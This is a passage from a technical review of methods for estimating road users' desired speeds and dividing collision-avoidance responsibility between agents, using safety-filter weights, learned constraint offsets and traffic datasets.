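Traffic engineers have studied desired speeds for longer, because their simulations depend on them. When a driver is stuck behind a truck, their speed shows only the minimum they would like to drive. Leaving out stuck drivers biases the estimate downward, because drivers who want to go faster get stuck more often. *Unified approach to estimating free speed distributions* (Hoogendoorn, 2005) adapts a statistical method that medical researchers use when they lose track of some patients before a study ends. The adapted method includes drivers who are only probably held up. It gives a distribution of desired speeds for a whole road,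 but an analyst dividing responsibility between two drivers needs each driver's own desired speed.

Baumann, Weyland and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Desired Speeds from Vehicle Trajectory Data*, tried to estimate individual drivers' desired speeds from drone footage of 11,488 vehicles on a German motorway with no speed limit. They looked for stretches of at least six seconds in which a vehicle had at least five seconds' headway, and took the highest speed it reached. The resulting distributions were 5 to 10 kilometres per hour above those from the older statistical approach. For 40 per cent of the vehicles, the estimate also differed by 5 to 7 kilometres per hour between one free stretch and another, so a driver may not have a single desired speed. *Free flow speed estimation* points out that a fixed headway threshold can bias the result, because drivers differ in when they feel held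 up.

Another option is to fit a car-following model that includes desired speed as a parameter. This works badly when the recording contains no free driving. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) reports a fitted desired speed of 58 kilometres per hour for one recording and about 250 for two others, which was the highest value the search allowed. An analyst who used 250 as a baseline would greatly overestimate how far a driver in a traffic jam was deviating from their desired speed.

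*Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) adds that a higher desired speed and a longer following gap partly cancel out in the fit, so a fast driver who keeps well back can resemble a slower one who follows closely. *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018) used a large set of ordinary driving data and still found a mean desired speed of 105.6 kilometres per hour by fitting and 82.1 by direct observation, with a correlation of only 0.33 between the two. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025), a review of the most widely studied car-following model, reports that the problem persists in models with random variation.

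### Goals, planners and learned policies

A speed alone can't describe a driver who wants to change lanes. For the lane-swap data, Remy and colleagues wrote a policy by hand. The desired sideways acceleration is

$$-0.022\,(x + 4.7)\,\tanh\big(0.8\,(y - y_{\text{goal}})\big),$$

where $x$ is the car's position along the road, $y$ is its sideways position and $y_{\text{goal}}$ is the centre of the other lane. The factor in $x$ makes the steering more urgent as the car travels further without changing lanes. For a car 3.5 metres from its goal, the desired acceleration is about 0.1 metres per second squared at $x = 0$ and 2.3 at $x = 100$.

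For speed, a car behind the other wants to keep its current speed. A car that is level or ahead wants a forward acceleration of

$$1 - \tanh(r\,\dot r),$$

where $r$ is the other car's position along the road minus its own. This is nearly 2 metres per second squared if the other car is closing in fast, and nearly zero if the car in front is already pulling away.

This formula conflicts with the definition of a desired control because it depends on the other car's position and speed. A driver who speeds up to clear the way may be accommodating the other car, but under this policy the acceleration counts as something the driver wanted anyway. If the driver in front holds a steady speed while the other closes in, the deviation from the policy is almost 2. Remy's team acknowledge that finding the best policy is hard and suggest learning it from data.

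Running a planner as though nobody else were there fits the definition better, and it can account for the driver's destination and the shape of the road. But the planner needs a description of what the driver values. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) describes a system that learns these values from recordings, then plans again in a simulation where another driver did not take a particular action. In one scene, the simulation suggests that a car would have slowed down if another had carried straight on.

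An analyst can remove a single action to find what it caused, but has to remove the other car entirely to find a desired control. The rewards also come from driving in traffic, so they may already reflect some accommodation of other drivers.

Learning a policy directly has a similar weakness. *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (Sun and Murphey, 2025) splits group recordings into individual trajectories and trains a "non-interactive policy" that takes only one agent's state as input. Its model then penalises each agent for departing from this policy, much as a deviation weight does. With only 50 simulated trials of five agents, the combined model performed about as well as the program that had generated the data. But the agents in those trials were avoiding each other throughout. If everyone slows down near others, the non-interactive policy learns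 the slower speed, and this usual courtesy no longer counts as a deviation.

Recordings of people who are alone would give a better baseline. In a simulator, researchers could have each participant drive the empty road first, then add the other car. That baseline would still be approximate, given how much Baumann and colleagues' drivers varied, but it wouldn't include adjustments the driver made for the other car.

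### What others could expect

Even if we knew people's desires perfectly, measuring deviations from them would give high scores to people who want to go too fast. Suppose the left walker wants to sprint at 3 metres per second, the right walker wants to walk at 1, and both slow to 0.208. Measured from their desires, the left walker made 78 per cent of the correction. A reckless driver who brakes hard from an excessive speed scores well for the same reason. That score is correct under Remy's definition, because the driver did give up a lot, but it isn't evidence of careful driving.

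A more aggressive desired control could also raise a machine's score. To test their safety filter, Cosner and colleagues created a deliberately irresponsible desired control by adding 1 metre per second squared of acceleration to commands from a model of human-like driving. If the filter removed exactly that addition, the car would follow the model's original commands but appear to have made a concession.

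One fix is to cap each desired control at what the law allows. If running is against the rules and the limit is 1 metre per second, each walker made half of the correction. A driver who remains above the limit even after braking gets a negative deviation, which seems right. But a lawful speed can be reckless in fog, and where most people exceed the limit, the capped control poorly describes what they wanted.

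Another option is to use a norm as the baseline, meaning the action that others could reasonably expect. George and colleagues' causal measure uses a formal version of this. Suppose custom requires the left walker in the original footage to stop and lets the right walker advance at 0.417 metres per second. The left walker then did 0.267 metres per second more than expected, and the right walker did 0.267 less. Neither has a responsibility share, because the expected actions are already safe together and need no correction. When a norm fully settles who gives way, an analyst can therefore measure how far each person exceeded or fell short of it, but not what fraction of a correction each made.

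Reporting both comparisons seems best. The sprinter's deviation of 2.792 metres per second includes 2 to reach a lawful pace and 0.792 below it, and the right walker also gave up 0.792. The full deviation describes what the sprinter sacrificed, while the part below the lawful pace is a fairer measure of what the sprinter did for the other person. An analyst can also calculate that part without knowing how fast the sprinter wanted to go.

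### Checking how much the baseline matters

An analyst can test a conclusion by choosing a range of plausible desired controls for each agent and recalculating the shares for every combination. If a model learned the shares, the analyst has to refit it each time. For motorway speeds, the differences Baumann and colleagues found suggest a range at least 5 to 10 kilometres per hour wide. Trying a different kind of baseline can also help, since every version of one kind may err in the same direction.

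If each walker in the original footage wanted to advance at between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second, the left walker's share of responsibility lies between 67 and 93 per cent. We can conclude that the left walker took most of the responsibility, but not that the share was 80 per cent.

The analyst can also calculate which desired speeds would overturn the conclusion. The left walker's share falls to half only if that walker wanted to advance 0.95 metres per second more slowly than the right walker. If the right walker wanted to go at 1 metre per second, the left walker would have to have wanted to go at 0.05, which is almost standing still. The analyst can then look for evidence of that, such as signs that the left walker was waiting for someone.

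Shares are least reliable when the needed correction is small. An error of 0.1 metres per second in the left walker's desired speed changes the share by roughly one percentage point if the walker wanted to advance at about 1 metre per second, but by 8 to 11 points if the walker wanted to stand still. An analyst should therefore report the needed correction alongside each share, and leave out moments when the correction is smaller than the uncertainty in the desired controls.

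## Estimating responsibility shares from recorded human behaviour

An analyst who has a safety condition and a desired control for each person can work out the shares for one moment by hand. Describing how people usually share responsibility requires data from thousands of moments and a rule for how the shares depend on the situation, such as who is in front or who is faster. Cosner and colleagues assume that drivers obeyed a rule that includes constraint offsets, and look for the strictest such rule that fits the recordings. Remy and colleagues treat deviation weights as settings of a safety filter, and adjust them until the filter's output matches what people did.

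### Offsets as a rule that drivers obeyed

Cosner's team assumes that each driver minimises some unknown cost while meeting their own part of the split constraint:

$$k_i \geq \gamma_i, \qquad \text{where} \quad k_i = a_i u_i + \frac{c}{N}.$$

The agent's contribution $k_i$ depends only on positions, speeds and actions, all of which appear in a recording, so the offset $\gamma_i$ is the only unknown.

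The method starts from the constrained problem of finding the offsets closest to an even split (those with the smallest norm) that satisfy two conditions at every recorded moment. Each agent's contribution must be at least as large as its offset, and the offsets must sum to zero or more.

In the footage of the two walkers 1.5 metres apart, the left one backs away at 0.267 metres per second and the right one advances at 0.683. Their contributions are 1.425 and −1.425. Each walker's offset cannot exceed that walker's contribution, and the two offsets must sum to at least zero, so the offsets must be 1.425 and −1.425. The main advantage of this method is that the analyst doesn't have to guess how fast either walker wanted to go.

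Real recordings contain measurement errors and careless drivers, so there may be no offsets that satisfy every condition. Cosner's team replaces the conditions with penalties and minimises

$$\lVert \gamma \rVert + \lambda_1 \sum_{\text{data}} \sum_i \big[\gamma_i - k_i\big]_+ + \lambda_2 \sum_{\text{data}} \Big[-\sum_i \gamma_i\Big]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. A penalty of this shape is known as a hinge loss. It costs nothing while its condition holds and grows in proportion to any violation. The team set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and $\lambda_2$ to 10, which makes a negative sum especially expensive. Still, the safety proof for offsets needs the sum to be at least zero everywhere, and a penalty only discourages negative sums. In a scene unlike the training data, the learned offsets could break the requirement.

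Many offsets can also fit the same behaviour. If both walkers stand still 1.5 metres apart, each contributes 0.625, so any offset from 0 to 0.625 fits. The norm alone would select zero, but Cosner's team argues for the largest offset the demonstrations allow, because it makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

To see why, suppose the left walker can choose among speeds from −1 to 1 metre per second in steps of 0.1, all equally attractive. An offset of zero permits 13 of the 21 speeds, so the probability of standing still is 1 in 13. An offset of 0.625 permits 11, which raises the probability to 1 in 11. Any larger offset rules out standing still, so the probability drops to zero.

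The speeds don't have to be equally attractive. If the walker gets reward $R(u)$ from action $u$, the standard maximum-entropy model gives it the probability

$$\frac{e^{R(u)}}{\sum_{v \text{ permitted}} e^{R(v)}}.$$

A larger offset removes terms from the sum in the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged, so the probability can only rise until the offset forbids $u$ itself. The analyst can therefore choose the largest offset that still permits $u$ without knowing anyone's reward. This adds one term to the loss, $-\lambda_3 \sum \gamma_i$, with $\lambda_3$ set to 0.01.

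This argument gives the direction of the improvement but not its size. If the left walker stopped to tie a shoelace, walking forward had almost no appeal, so forbidding it would barely change the probability of standing still. The extra term rewards the larger offset just as much in this case. When it is unclear whether people acted as they wanted to or as they had to, the method effectively assumes they had to, as often as the data permit. It therefore assigns two people who stop for a chat more responsibility each than an even split requires.

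The extra term also determines what the offset measures. If the data contain many drivers in nearly the same situation, and we ignore the norm and the condition on the sum, each unit increase in the offset improves the objective by 0.01 units per recording and worsens it by 1 unit for each recording whose contribution falls below the offset. The offset therefore settles where about 1 per cent of drivers contribute less. It describes the minimum that almost everyone contributes, and a few unusually generous drivers do not change it. This minimum is useful for a machine that has to rely on strangers, but it does not describe well what a typical driver does.

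### Patterns in Boston traffic

Cosner's team trained a network on driving recordings from Boston's Seaport district in the nuScenes dataset. For each pair of vehicles, the network takes their relative positions and motions and an overhead image of the scene labelled by type of surface and object. A standard image-recognition network, ResNet-18, condenses the image into 256 numbers, and two further layers combine these with the vehicle data to produce a single offset. The team included only vehicles, not pedestrians, and obtained accelerations and turning rates by fitting smooth curves to the recorded positions and headings.

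The barrier function is calculated by taking the smallest distance there would be between the two vehicles over the next second if both kept their speed and heading, then subtracting 0.4 metres. Many safety methods assume hard braking instead. Cosner's team assumed constant speed and heading because this is closer to how people normally drive.

The network gave the car behind a larger offset than the car in front on a two-lane road and at a four-way intersection. An example shows how this pattern can arise. Suppose the car behind is going at 12 metres per second and the car in front at 10, with 3 metres between them. After a second of coasting the gap would be 1 metre, so the barrier function is 0.6. It is allowed to fall by at most half its value per second, or 0.3, but it is already falling by 2 per second. The two cars' accelerations have to make up the difference of 1.7.

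In an even split, the rear car would brake at 0.85 metres per second squared and the front car would speed up at the same rate. Few drivers speed up because a car is approaching from behind. If the front driver holds a steady speed and the rear driver brakes at 1.7, the offsets are −0.85 and +0.85. When drivers in front don't react to the cars behind them, the offsets reflect the familiar rule that the car behind must keep its distance.

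The absolute size of an offset is harder to interpret. On the two-lane road, the offset was positive in every case the team plotted, which they take as a sign of conservative driving. It could also mean that the cars had plenty of room. Two cars travelling 20 metres apart at the same steady speed each contribute 4.9 without doing anything, and by the likelihood argument both offsets rise toward that figure. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between front and rear, since both cars have the same room at a given distance.

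The intersection result is less convincing. The network gave a stopped car a large offset toward a vehicle crossing in front of it, whatever that vehicle's position and speed. This agrees with the intuition that a stopped driver should not pull out, but a driver who is waiting at a red light and not thinking about the other car contributes exactly as much to the result as one who is deliberately yielding.

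The data had no lane directions, so the team used only pairs of vehicles whose headings differed by at most 100 degrees. This excludes most oncoming traffic, and the team acknowledges that it limits where the network applies.

On held-out recordings, drivers broke the learned constraint 9.51 per cent of the time, compared with 8.13 per cent for a constraint that splits responsibility evenly. They broke a constraint that guards against the worst the other driver could do 43.99 per cent of the time. This much higher rate is good evidence that drivers rely on each other. The small difference between the first two rates is weaker evidence for the even split, because the likelihood term is designed to make the learned constraint as strict as possible, and people break stricter rules more often. It would be fairer to compare how probable each constraint makes the drivers' actions.

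George and colleagues object that learned offsets leave out the philosophical idea of responsibility and so cannot assign responsibility for past interactions. They suggest using their causal measure in training. This would supply the labels the field lacks, but the network would then learn who restricted whom, and the one who restricted the other may be the one who did not make the correction.

### Adjusting a filter until it matches people

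Remy and colleagues turn the weighted safety filter into a model of human behaviour. Given each person's desired control and a set of weights, the filter predicts what everyone will do. The weights are unknown, so the team searches for those whose predictions best match the recording. This is a bi-level problem, with the filter's own minimisation nested inside the search, and each round of the search has four steps:

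1. Take one unrestricted number per agent, starting from an arbitrary guess, and convert them to positive weights that sum to one. The conversion, called a softmax, takes the exponential of each number and divides by the total.
2. Run the filter on each recorded moment in the batch.
3. Measure the average error between the predicted and recorded actions.
4. Calculate how the error would change with each number, and move the numbers a small step in the direction that reduces it.

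For the walkers, we again assume that both wanted to advance at 1 metre per second, and we leave out the small penalty on control size. With equal weights, the filter predicts that each will advance at 0.208 metres per second. Both predictions are off by 0.475, because the left walker moved backwards and the right walker advanced faster than predicted. Lowering the left walker's weight by 0.1 moves both predictions 0.158 closer to the observed velocities. The search keeps lowering this weight until it reaches 0.2, where the predictions match the footage.

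Here the filter's answer has a simple formula that can be differentiated by hand. With several agents and limits on their controls, a solver has to find the answer iteratively, and step 4 needs the derivative of the solver's output. In *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method*, Tracy and Manchester (2024) explain that differentiating through the solver's iterations is a bad idea because branches in the code can cut off the derivative and numerical precision decays quickly.

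The alternative uses the conditions that hold at the solution. The filter is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a quadratic function subject to linear constraints. Its solution $z$, including the multipliers on the constraints, satisfies a set of equations $r(z, w) = 0$, where $w$ stands for the weights. If the weights change slightly, the solution has to change so that the equations still hold. The implicit function theorem then gives

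$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial w} = -\left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial z}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial r}{\partial w}.$$

A computer can evaluate this by solving a linear system of the kind the solver already handles. Each recorded moment is a separate small problem, so the computer can process a batch in parallel.

The derivative jumps at the point where the safety constraint starts to take effect, because the weights influence the prediction on only one side of that point. Tracy and Manchester first solve the program precisely, then relax the solution by replacing the sharp boundary with a smooth logarithmic penalty, and take the derivative at the relaxed solution. *A Differentiable Interior-Point Method in Single Precision* (2026) follows the same sequence. The smoothing makes the search more stable, but the derivatives come from a slightly different problem.

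Positive weights cannot describe every behaviour. When the constraint takes effect, the basic filter always predicts that the agents will together make exactly the needed correction, each pushing in the helpful direction. If both walkers stand still, they correct by 2 metres per second when 1.583 would have been enough. The filter's closest prediction, which comes from equal weights, is that both will move forward at 0.208 metres per second. The offsets can represent this joint caution because both can be positive. Positive weights also cannot describe the startled driver who swerves toward the other car and so has a negative share. Remy and colleagues noted in 2026 that a weight could in principle be negative, and tested models that allow negative weights.

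### Weights that depend on the situation

Remy's team uses a neural network to calculate the weights from the agents' state and, if available, information about the road. The agents' division of the correction can therefore vary between encounters, which a single set of weights would not allow. The four steps stay the same, except that the last one adjusts the network's parameters.

The network gives the same weights to any two drivers in the same state, even if one is courteous and the other pushy. It therefore estimates how people in that state tend to behave, although responsibility is defined in terms of an agent's willingness to deviate, which sounds like a trait of a particular driver.

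The numbering of agents in a recording is arbitrary, so changing it shouldn't affect how responsibility is divided among them. Remy's team formalises this with three conditions. Reordering the other agents must leave an agent's weight unchanged, exchanging two agents' states must exchange their weights, and the weights must sum to one. An ambulance can still be weighted differently from other cars under these conditions, provided that the state records which agent is the ambulance.

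The team builds in these conditions by using one function to score every agent. An ordinary network would have to learn them from examples. To score an agent, the team lists it first, evaluates the function for every ordering of the others and adds up the results. A softmax then turns the scores into weights. The number of orderings per agent grows from 120 in a group of six to 362,880 in a group of ten, and the team left larger groups to future work.

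Two agents need only one comparison. Let $r$ be the position and velocity of the second agent relative to the first. Exchanging the agents reverses the sign of $r$, so the team sets the first agent's weight to

$$w_1(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh(\phi(r) - \phi(-r))\big),$$

where $\phi$ is any network with a single output. Reversing $r$ flips the sign inside the hyperbolic tangent, so the two agents' weights always sum to one.

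### Recovering weights that were known in advance

Remy's team first tested the method on artificial data. They chose the weights, generated 128 random combinations of states and desired controls, ran the filter on them and added noise with a variance of 0.1 to the resulting actions. They then tried to recover the weights, starting from a random guess. One test had two agents moving along a line, as in the walker example, and the other had six agents moving in two dimensions by controlling their accelerations.

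The estimates quickly converged on the true weights in both tests, and the method also tracked weights that changed over time. Calculation time grew in proportion to the number of samples, and an ordinary laptop could run the calculations. The team thinks the method could estimate shares live from small batches of incoming data.

The six-agent result is the more impressive of the two. The barrier applied only to the closest pair, so apart from the penalty on control size, each sample carried information about only two of the six weights. The 15 possible pairs averaged fewer than nine samples each.

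Averaging over 128 samples made the noise less of an obstacle. Its variance of 0.1 means a typical error of about 0.32, which is large compared with a desired speed of 1. But if the needed correction in every sample were as large as the walkers', averaging would reduce the typical error in the weight to about 0.012.

These tests show that the search works and that the data contain enough information when the model is correct. They can't show that people behave like the filter, because the filter produced the data. The estimation step also received the correct safety condition and desired controls, which an analyst studying real people has to guess. A harder test would generate actions using one desired speed or permitted rate of decrease, then estimate the weights using a different one.

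### Two drivers swapping lanes

Remy's team took its data on human behaviour from existing simulator recordings. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (Schmerling, Leung and colleagues, 2017) describes the 1,105 recorded trials, in which two people had to swap lanes within 135 metres of straight road without talking to each other. One car started at 29 metres per second, about 65 miles per hour, and the other at the same speed or 2 metres per second faster or slower. The faster car started 2, 4 or 6 metres behind, so the cars would draw level after one, two or three seconds if neither driver accelerated or braked. An alarm sounded above 38 metres per second to discourage people from driving as though in a video game.

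The task suits this kind of research because no traffic rule determines who should go first. But the recordings come from only 19 pairs of drivers, with an average of 58 trials per pair. By the later trials, the partners may have learned each other's habits, which strangers on a highway cannot do.

Remy and colleagues used a small network with three hidden layers of 16 units. Its only inputs are the cars' relative position and velocity, not how much road is left, so it can't represent drivers who become more willing to give way as the end approaches. The team also added a left-right mirror image of every recording to remove any effect of the starting lane, then trained separate models on four selections of the data.

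In one trial, one car started 3 metres behind the other and 2 metres per second faster, overtook it, and changed lanes first. According to the model, the slower car took more responsibility early on, when it braked to let the other pass. The overtaking car's responsibility rose once it was ahead and its driver wanted to change lanes, but the other car was still beside it.

The team calls this a sanity check, which seems about right, since the network has roughly 640 adjustable parameters and a five-second trial contains about 50 recorded moments. The hand-written desired control may also contribute to the later rise. Because that control becomes more urgent along the road, a driver who steers steadily will appear to be holding back more and more.

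In this encounter, a network without the symmetry condition gave poor results when the cars were in arrangements that the trial didn't contain. Adding copies of the data with the two cars' labels swapped fixed most of this, and the symmetric network did about as well without the copies.

In the equal-start trials, the cars began side by side at the same speed. The model gave both drivers equal responsibility at every relative position and speed.

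Part of this result follows from the set-up. When two cars are side by side at the same speed, the mirror image of the scene is the same scene with the labels swapped. Symmetry requires the two drivers' weights to sum to one, and the mirrored data push the weights toward equality, so the model is almost forced to give each driver half. Schmerling and colleagues found that the car in the left lane went first in only 38.2 per cent of these trials, so the starting lane did help predict who would yield, but the mirroring deliberately removed that information.

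The set-up doesn't explain why the split stayed equal after one car had pulled ahead. Remy's team attributes this to contradictory examples, since some drivers accelerated and others braked in similar situations, and a single estimate per situation has to average them. If one driver makes 80 per cent of the correction in half of the encounters and 20 per cent in the rest, the average is an equal split, which occurred in none of them. For this reason, the team's 2026 successor replaces the single estimate with a distribution.

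The third selection contained trials in which the faster car started behind and went first. When the cars were level, the model gave the faster car a much larger weight, and so less of the responsibility. This is correct, but the team had chosen these trials because the slower car yielded. The result confirms that the method can detect a consistent pattern, but it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

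The model trained on all trials looked much like the previous one. This fits the raw counts. In trials with unequal speeds, the faster car went first 67 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on its lane and how far back it started, and it did so least often when it started furthest behind. The model follows the majority, so where a third of drivers did the opposite, its output does not show this.

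The four runs suggest that when drivers mostly agree about who yields, the method captures that agreement in a number that varies sensibly with the situation. However, the counts of who went first already showed the main finding. The weights add a moment-by-moment estimate of how much each driver gave up, which depends on the hand-written desired controls.

### When nobody has to give way

Most of the time, two people's desired controls are already safe together, so no correction is needed. Without the penalty on control size, the filter then returns the desired controls whatever the weights are, so these moments provide no information about responsibility.

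A neural network produces weights for every state, including states where the constraint is inactive. Remy's team shades those states in some of their plots so that readers can discount them. Anyone who uses the network's output without the plots needs to check whether the constraint is active, or they may infer a strong asymmetry in responsibility from an encounter where neither driver had to do anything.

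The penalty on control size makes matters worse. It gives the filter a unique answer when an agent's weight is zero, but it also acts when there is no conflict. With weight $w$ and penalty strength $\beta$, each agent's action then minimises

$$w\,(u - u_{\text{des}})^2 + \beta u^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u = \frac{w}{w + \beta}\; u_{\text{des}}.$$

Remy's team used a strength of 0.1 for the driving data. At that strength, an agent with a weight of 0.5 carries out only 83 per cent of its desired control, even with nobody else nearby. This false deviation grows as the weight falls.

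| Deviation weight | Part of the desired control carried out, with no conflict |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 89% |

Moments without conflict now influence the estimate, although they contain no information about responsibility. Suppose two cars are far apart, and the analyst assumes that both drivers want to accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared. One accelerates at 1 and the other at 1.33, perhaps because one habitually presses the pedal harder. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 reproduce both actions, so the method attributes most of a correction to the gentler driver, although no correction was needed. Because one network covers all situations, such errors can also spread to nearby states where the drivers are in conflict.

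The penalty also distorts real conflicts. In the walker example, it limits each walker's share to between 8 and 92 per cent, so the filter can't reproduce an encounter in which one walker makes the whole correction. Matching the footage, in which the left walker made 80 per cent of the correction, requires a left weight of 0.14 instead of 0.2.

Replacing the penalty on control size with a small extra penalty on each agent's deviation would remove the false deviations. The answer would still be unique, and the filter would return exactly the desired controls when there is no conflict. This change would not widen the range of shares, so the penalty should still be small.

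An analyst can also train the network only on moments when the needed correction is larger than the uncertainty in the desired controls. Nguyen and colleagues similarly ignore deviations below a noise threshold when they infer obstacles. In an ordinary recording of human traffic, this filter would discard much of the data, and the number of moments left is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the size of the original dataset.

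## Estimating shares when people resolve the same situation in different ways

Suppose a camera records many encounters between two walkers 1.5 metres apart, who both want to advance at 1 metre per second. In half of the encounters the left walker makes 80 per cent of the correction, and in the other half 20 per cent. Nothing visible beforehand distinguishes the two cases. If a model has to give one share $s$ for this situation, its average squared error is

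$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - s)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 - s)^2 = (s - 0.5)^2 + 0.09.$$

The best single answer is therefore an even split, which predicts that both walkers edge forward at 0.208 metres per second. But in the recordings, one walker always backs away at 0.267 metres per second and the other advances at 0.683. More data won't help, because the even split is already the best single answer. Switching to absolute error won't help either, since every share from 20 to 80 per cent then fits equally badly.

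Remy and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024, when their model gave both drivers equal responsibility throughout the lane swaps that began side by side. It also affects other driving models. *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* (2025) describes a car-following model with several hidden driving regimes. With only one regime, the model produces what the paper calls "Averaged Behavior". For roundabouts, *Towards the Safety-Relevant Dimension of Driver Behaviour* (2025) compares a single-state model with one in which drivers are either defensive or neutral. The two-state model fits interactions significantly better, even allowing for its five extra parameters.

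A model of responsibility could likewise give a distribution over shares instead of a single share, but ordinary squared error is unsuitable for training it. Suppose the true share is 80 per cent in half of encounters and 20 per cent in the other half, and the model correctly draws each value half the time. Half of its draws will not match the encounter and will be off by 0.6, so its average squared error is 0.18. Always predicting 50 per cent gives an error of only 0.09, so training on squared error would push the model back towards predicting the average.

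### A hidden variable for what the scene leaves open

In April 2026, Remy and colleagues dealt with this using a conditional variational autoencoder. This is a kind of neural network that accounts for varied outcomes with a hidden variable, a short list of numbers standing for whatever the visible scene doesn't settle. To predict what people will do, the model goes through four steps:

1. It takes each agent's type, position, velocity and heading over the past few seconds, and calculates a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for the hidden variable.
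2. It draws a value from that distribution.
3. Further layers of the network turn the value and the scene into a deviation weight for each agent.
4. A safety filter combines the weights with the desired controls to calculate everyone's action.

Repeating the last three steps gives different weights, and therefore different ways of resolving the same scene. The filter has one constraint for each pair of agents.

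Training uses a second network that also receives the actions people took. It proposes hidden values that suit the recorded encounter. If $z$ is the hidden variable, $s$ the scene, $u$ the recorded actions and $\hat u(z)$ the filter's output, training minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s, u)\,\Vert\, p(z \mid s)\big) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\,\lVert u - \hat u(z) \rVert^2,$$

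leaving out a constant. Here $p$ is the distribution based on the scene alone, and $q$ is the one that also uses the actions.

The second term penalises errors in the predicted actions. Because $z$ comes from $q$, the model can match an encounter in which the left walker backed away with weights that make the left walker back away, and it is no longer penalised for the other half of the encounters. The first term measures how far $q$ departs from $p$, and keeps the second network from putting all its information about the actions into $z$. Without this term, draws based on the scene alone could be useless. The constant $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the prediction error. If it is large, distinguishing the two outcomes reduces the penalty only slightly, and the model may average them.

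It would be simpler to make the deviation weights themselves the hidden variable. Remy's team decided against this because a Gaussian has only one peak. Fitted to weights that are 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half, it would peak at 0.5, a weight nobody used. Hidden variables with other distributions make training slower and less stable. The team therefore keeps the hidden variable Gaussian and lets the network bend it into another shape. For instance, if $z$ is a single number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula

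$$w_1 = 0.5 + 0.3\tanh(10z)$$

puts nearly half of the draws close to 0.2 and nearly half close to 0.8. Only about 8 per cent land between 0.27 and 0.73.

The model also has to draw the agents' weights jointly. If it drew 0.2 or 0.8 for each walker separately, both would get the same weight half the time, and the filter would again split the correction evenly. In the 2026 model, each agent has its own hidden values, but the network combines them all before producing any weights, so it can give one agent a high weight and the other a low one.

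The network is an adapted version of AgentFormer, an existing model for forecasting how groups of agents move. It can handle agents entering and leaving the scene, and its output doesn't depend on how they are numbered, so there is no need to go through every ordering, as there was in 2024.

### A corridor with two outcomes

Remy and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data, because only then could they check its estimates against the true weights. Two agents approach each other in a corridor, each with a constant desired acceleration. The agents' weights averaged 0.8 and 0.2 in half of the cases and the reverse in the other half, with a slightly more uneven split when the agents were further apart. The researchers ran the filter to get the actions, then trained the model on the scenes and actions without the weights.

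The model recovered both peaks, and its predicted accelerations closely matched the true distribution. A version whose hidden variable could take only a few separate values also worked, but it was sensitive to the number of values, so the team continued with the Gaussian version.

This goes further than the 2024 tests, which recovered one set of weights at a time, but like them, it relies on actions the filter itself generated.

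### Five minutes at an intersection

For real driving, the team used the INTERACTION dataset of drone-recorded traffic. They took 30,000 data points from five minutes at one multi-way intersection and kept a fifth of these for testing. Each point consists of one car, up to five of its nearest neighbours and up to three seconds of their past movement.

That is less data than it sounds. At ten frames per second, five minutes is only 3,000 moments, with an average of ten points each. Many of the points must show the same cars a fraction of a second apart, or the same group centred on a different car. The test data come from the same five minutes as the training data, so they can't show whether the model works at another junction, or at this one in heavier traffic.

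There are no true weights to compare with, so the team used the model to predict each car's path one second ahead. The average error in the table is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions. A miss is a prediction that is off by more than a metre at some point.

| Prediction from | Average error (m) | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Desired control alone | 0.406 | 49.3% |
| Weights with no restriction | 0.221 | 9.31% |
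| Positive weights that sum to one | 0.178 | 10.1% |
| Weights of zero or more | 0.185 | 9.80% |
| Weights down to a small negative limit | 0.216 | 8.74% |
| Weights between −1 and 1 | 0.209 | 8.83% |
| Actions predicted directly | 0.140 | 1.27% |

The last row comes from the same kind of network without the safety filter, so it can output any action. If we treat its results as the best this network can do, the five weight models close 70 to 86 per cent of the gap in average error and over 80 per cent of the gap in misses. Describing each driver with only a desired speed and one other number therefore achieves most of the unrestricted network's gain in accuracy.

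However, it misses about seven or eight times as often. This is partly due to the filter's form. When no safety constraint is active, the weight can only scale or reverse a car's desired acceleration. It can't make the car turn unless the desired control already does. Remy's team say they aren't offering a forecasting method, and for their purpose a less accurate but interpretable prediction may be worth having.

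### How much the weights contribute

Two of the five models gave the same weights in every scene. The model restricted to weights of zero or more gave everybody zero, and the model whose weights had to sum to one gave everybody an equal weight. Remy and colleagues attribute this to the recording, in which most cars were moving at a nearly constant velocity.

The filter's formula explains why training can lead to weights of zero. If an agent's weight is zero, the filter doesn't penalize deviation from the desired control, and only the small penalty on the size of the control remains. That penalty is lowest at zero acceleration, so each car keeps its velocity unless a safety constraint prevents it. The model has learned to predict constant velocity by setting every driver's weight to zero, which means treating them all as completely willing to deviate.

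The all-zero model contains no information about who gives way to whom, yet it still cuts misses from 49.3 to 9.80 per cent. Most of the improvement over the desired control therefore can't be evidence that the model has learned how drivers share responsibility. It mainly shows that assuming everyone carries on as they are predicts behaviour at a junction much better than assuming everyone wants to do 10 metres per second.

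A fairer test of the learned shares is to compare the models that varied their weights with the two that didn't. The best varying model has a miss rate of 8.74 per cent, about one percentage point lower than the all-zero model. That difference is larger than the team's reported variation of around 0.3 points, but it is small. The varying models also have a higher average error, at 0.209 to 0.221 metres, against 0.178 and 0.185 for the two that didn't vary their weights.

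Both results make sense if the varying models do better in the rare moments when someone brakes or pulls away sharply, and slightly worse the rest of the time. An analyst studying responsibility should care more about the rare moments. Average error may also make a model with two plausible outcomes look worse than it is, for the same reason that random draws scored worse than the even split at the start. If the error is averaged over the draws, every draw that doesn't match what happened adds to it, including reasonable ones.

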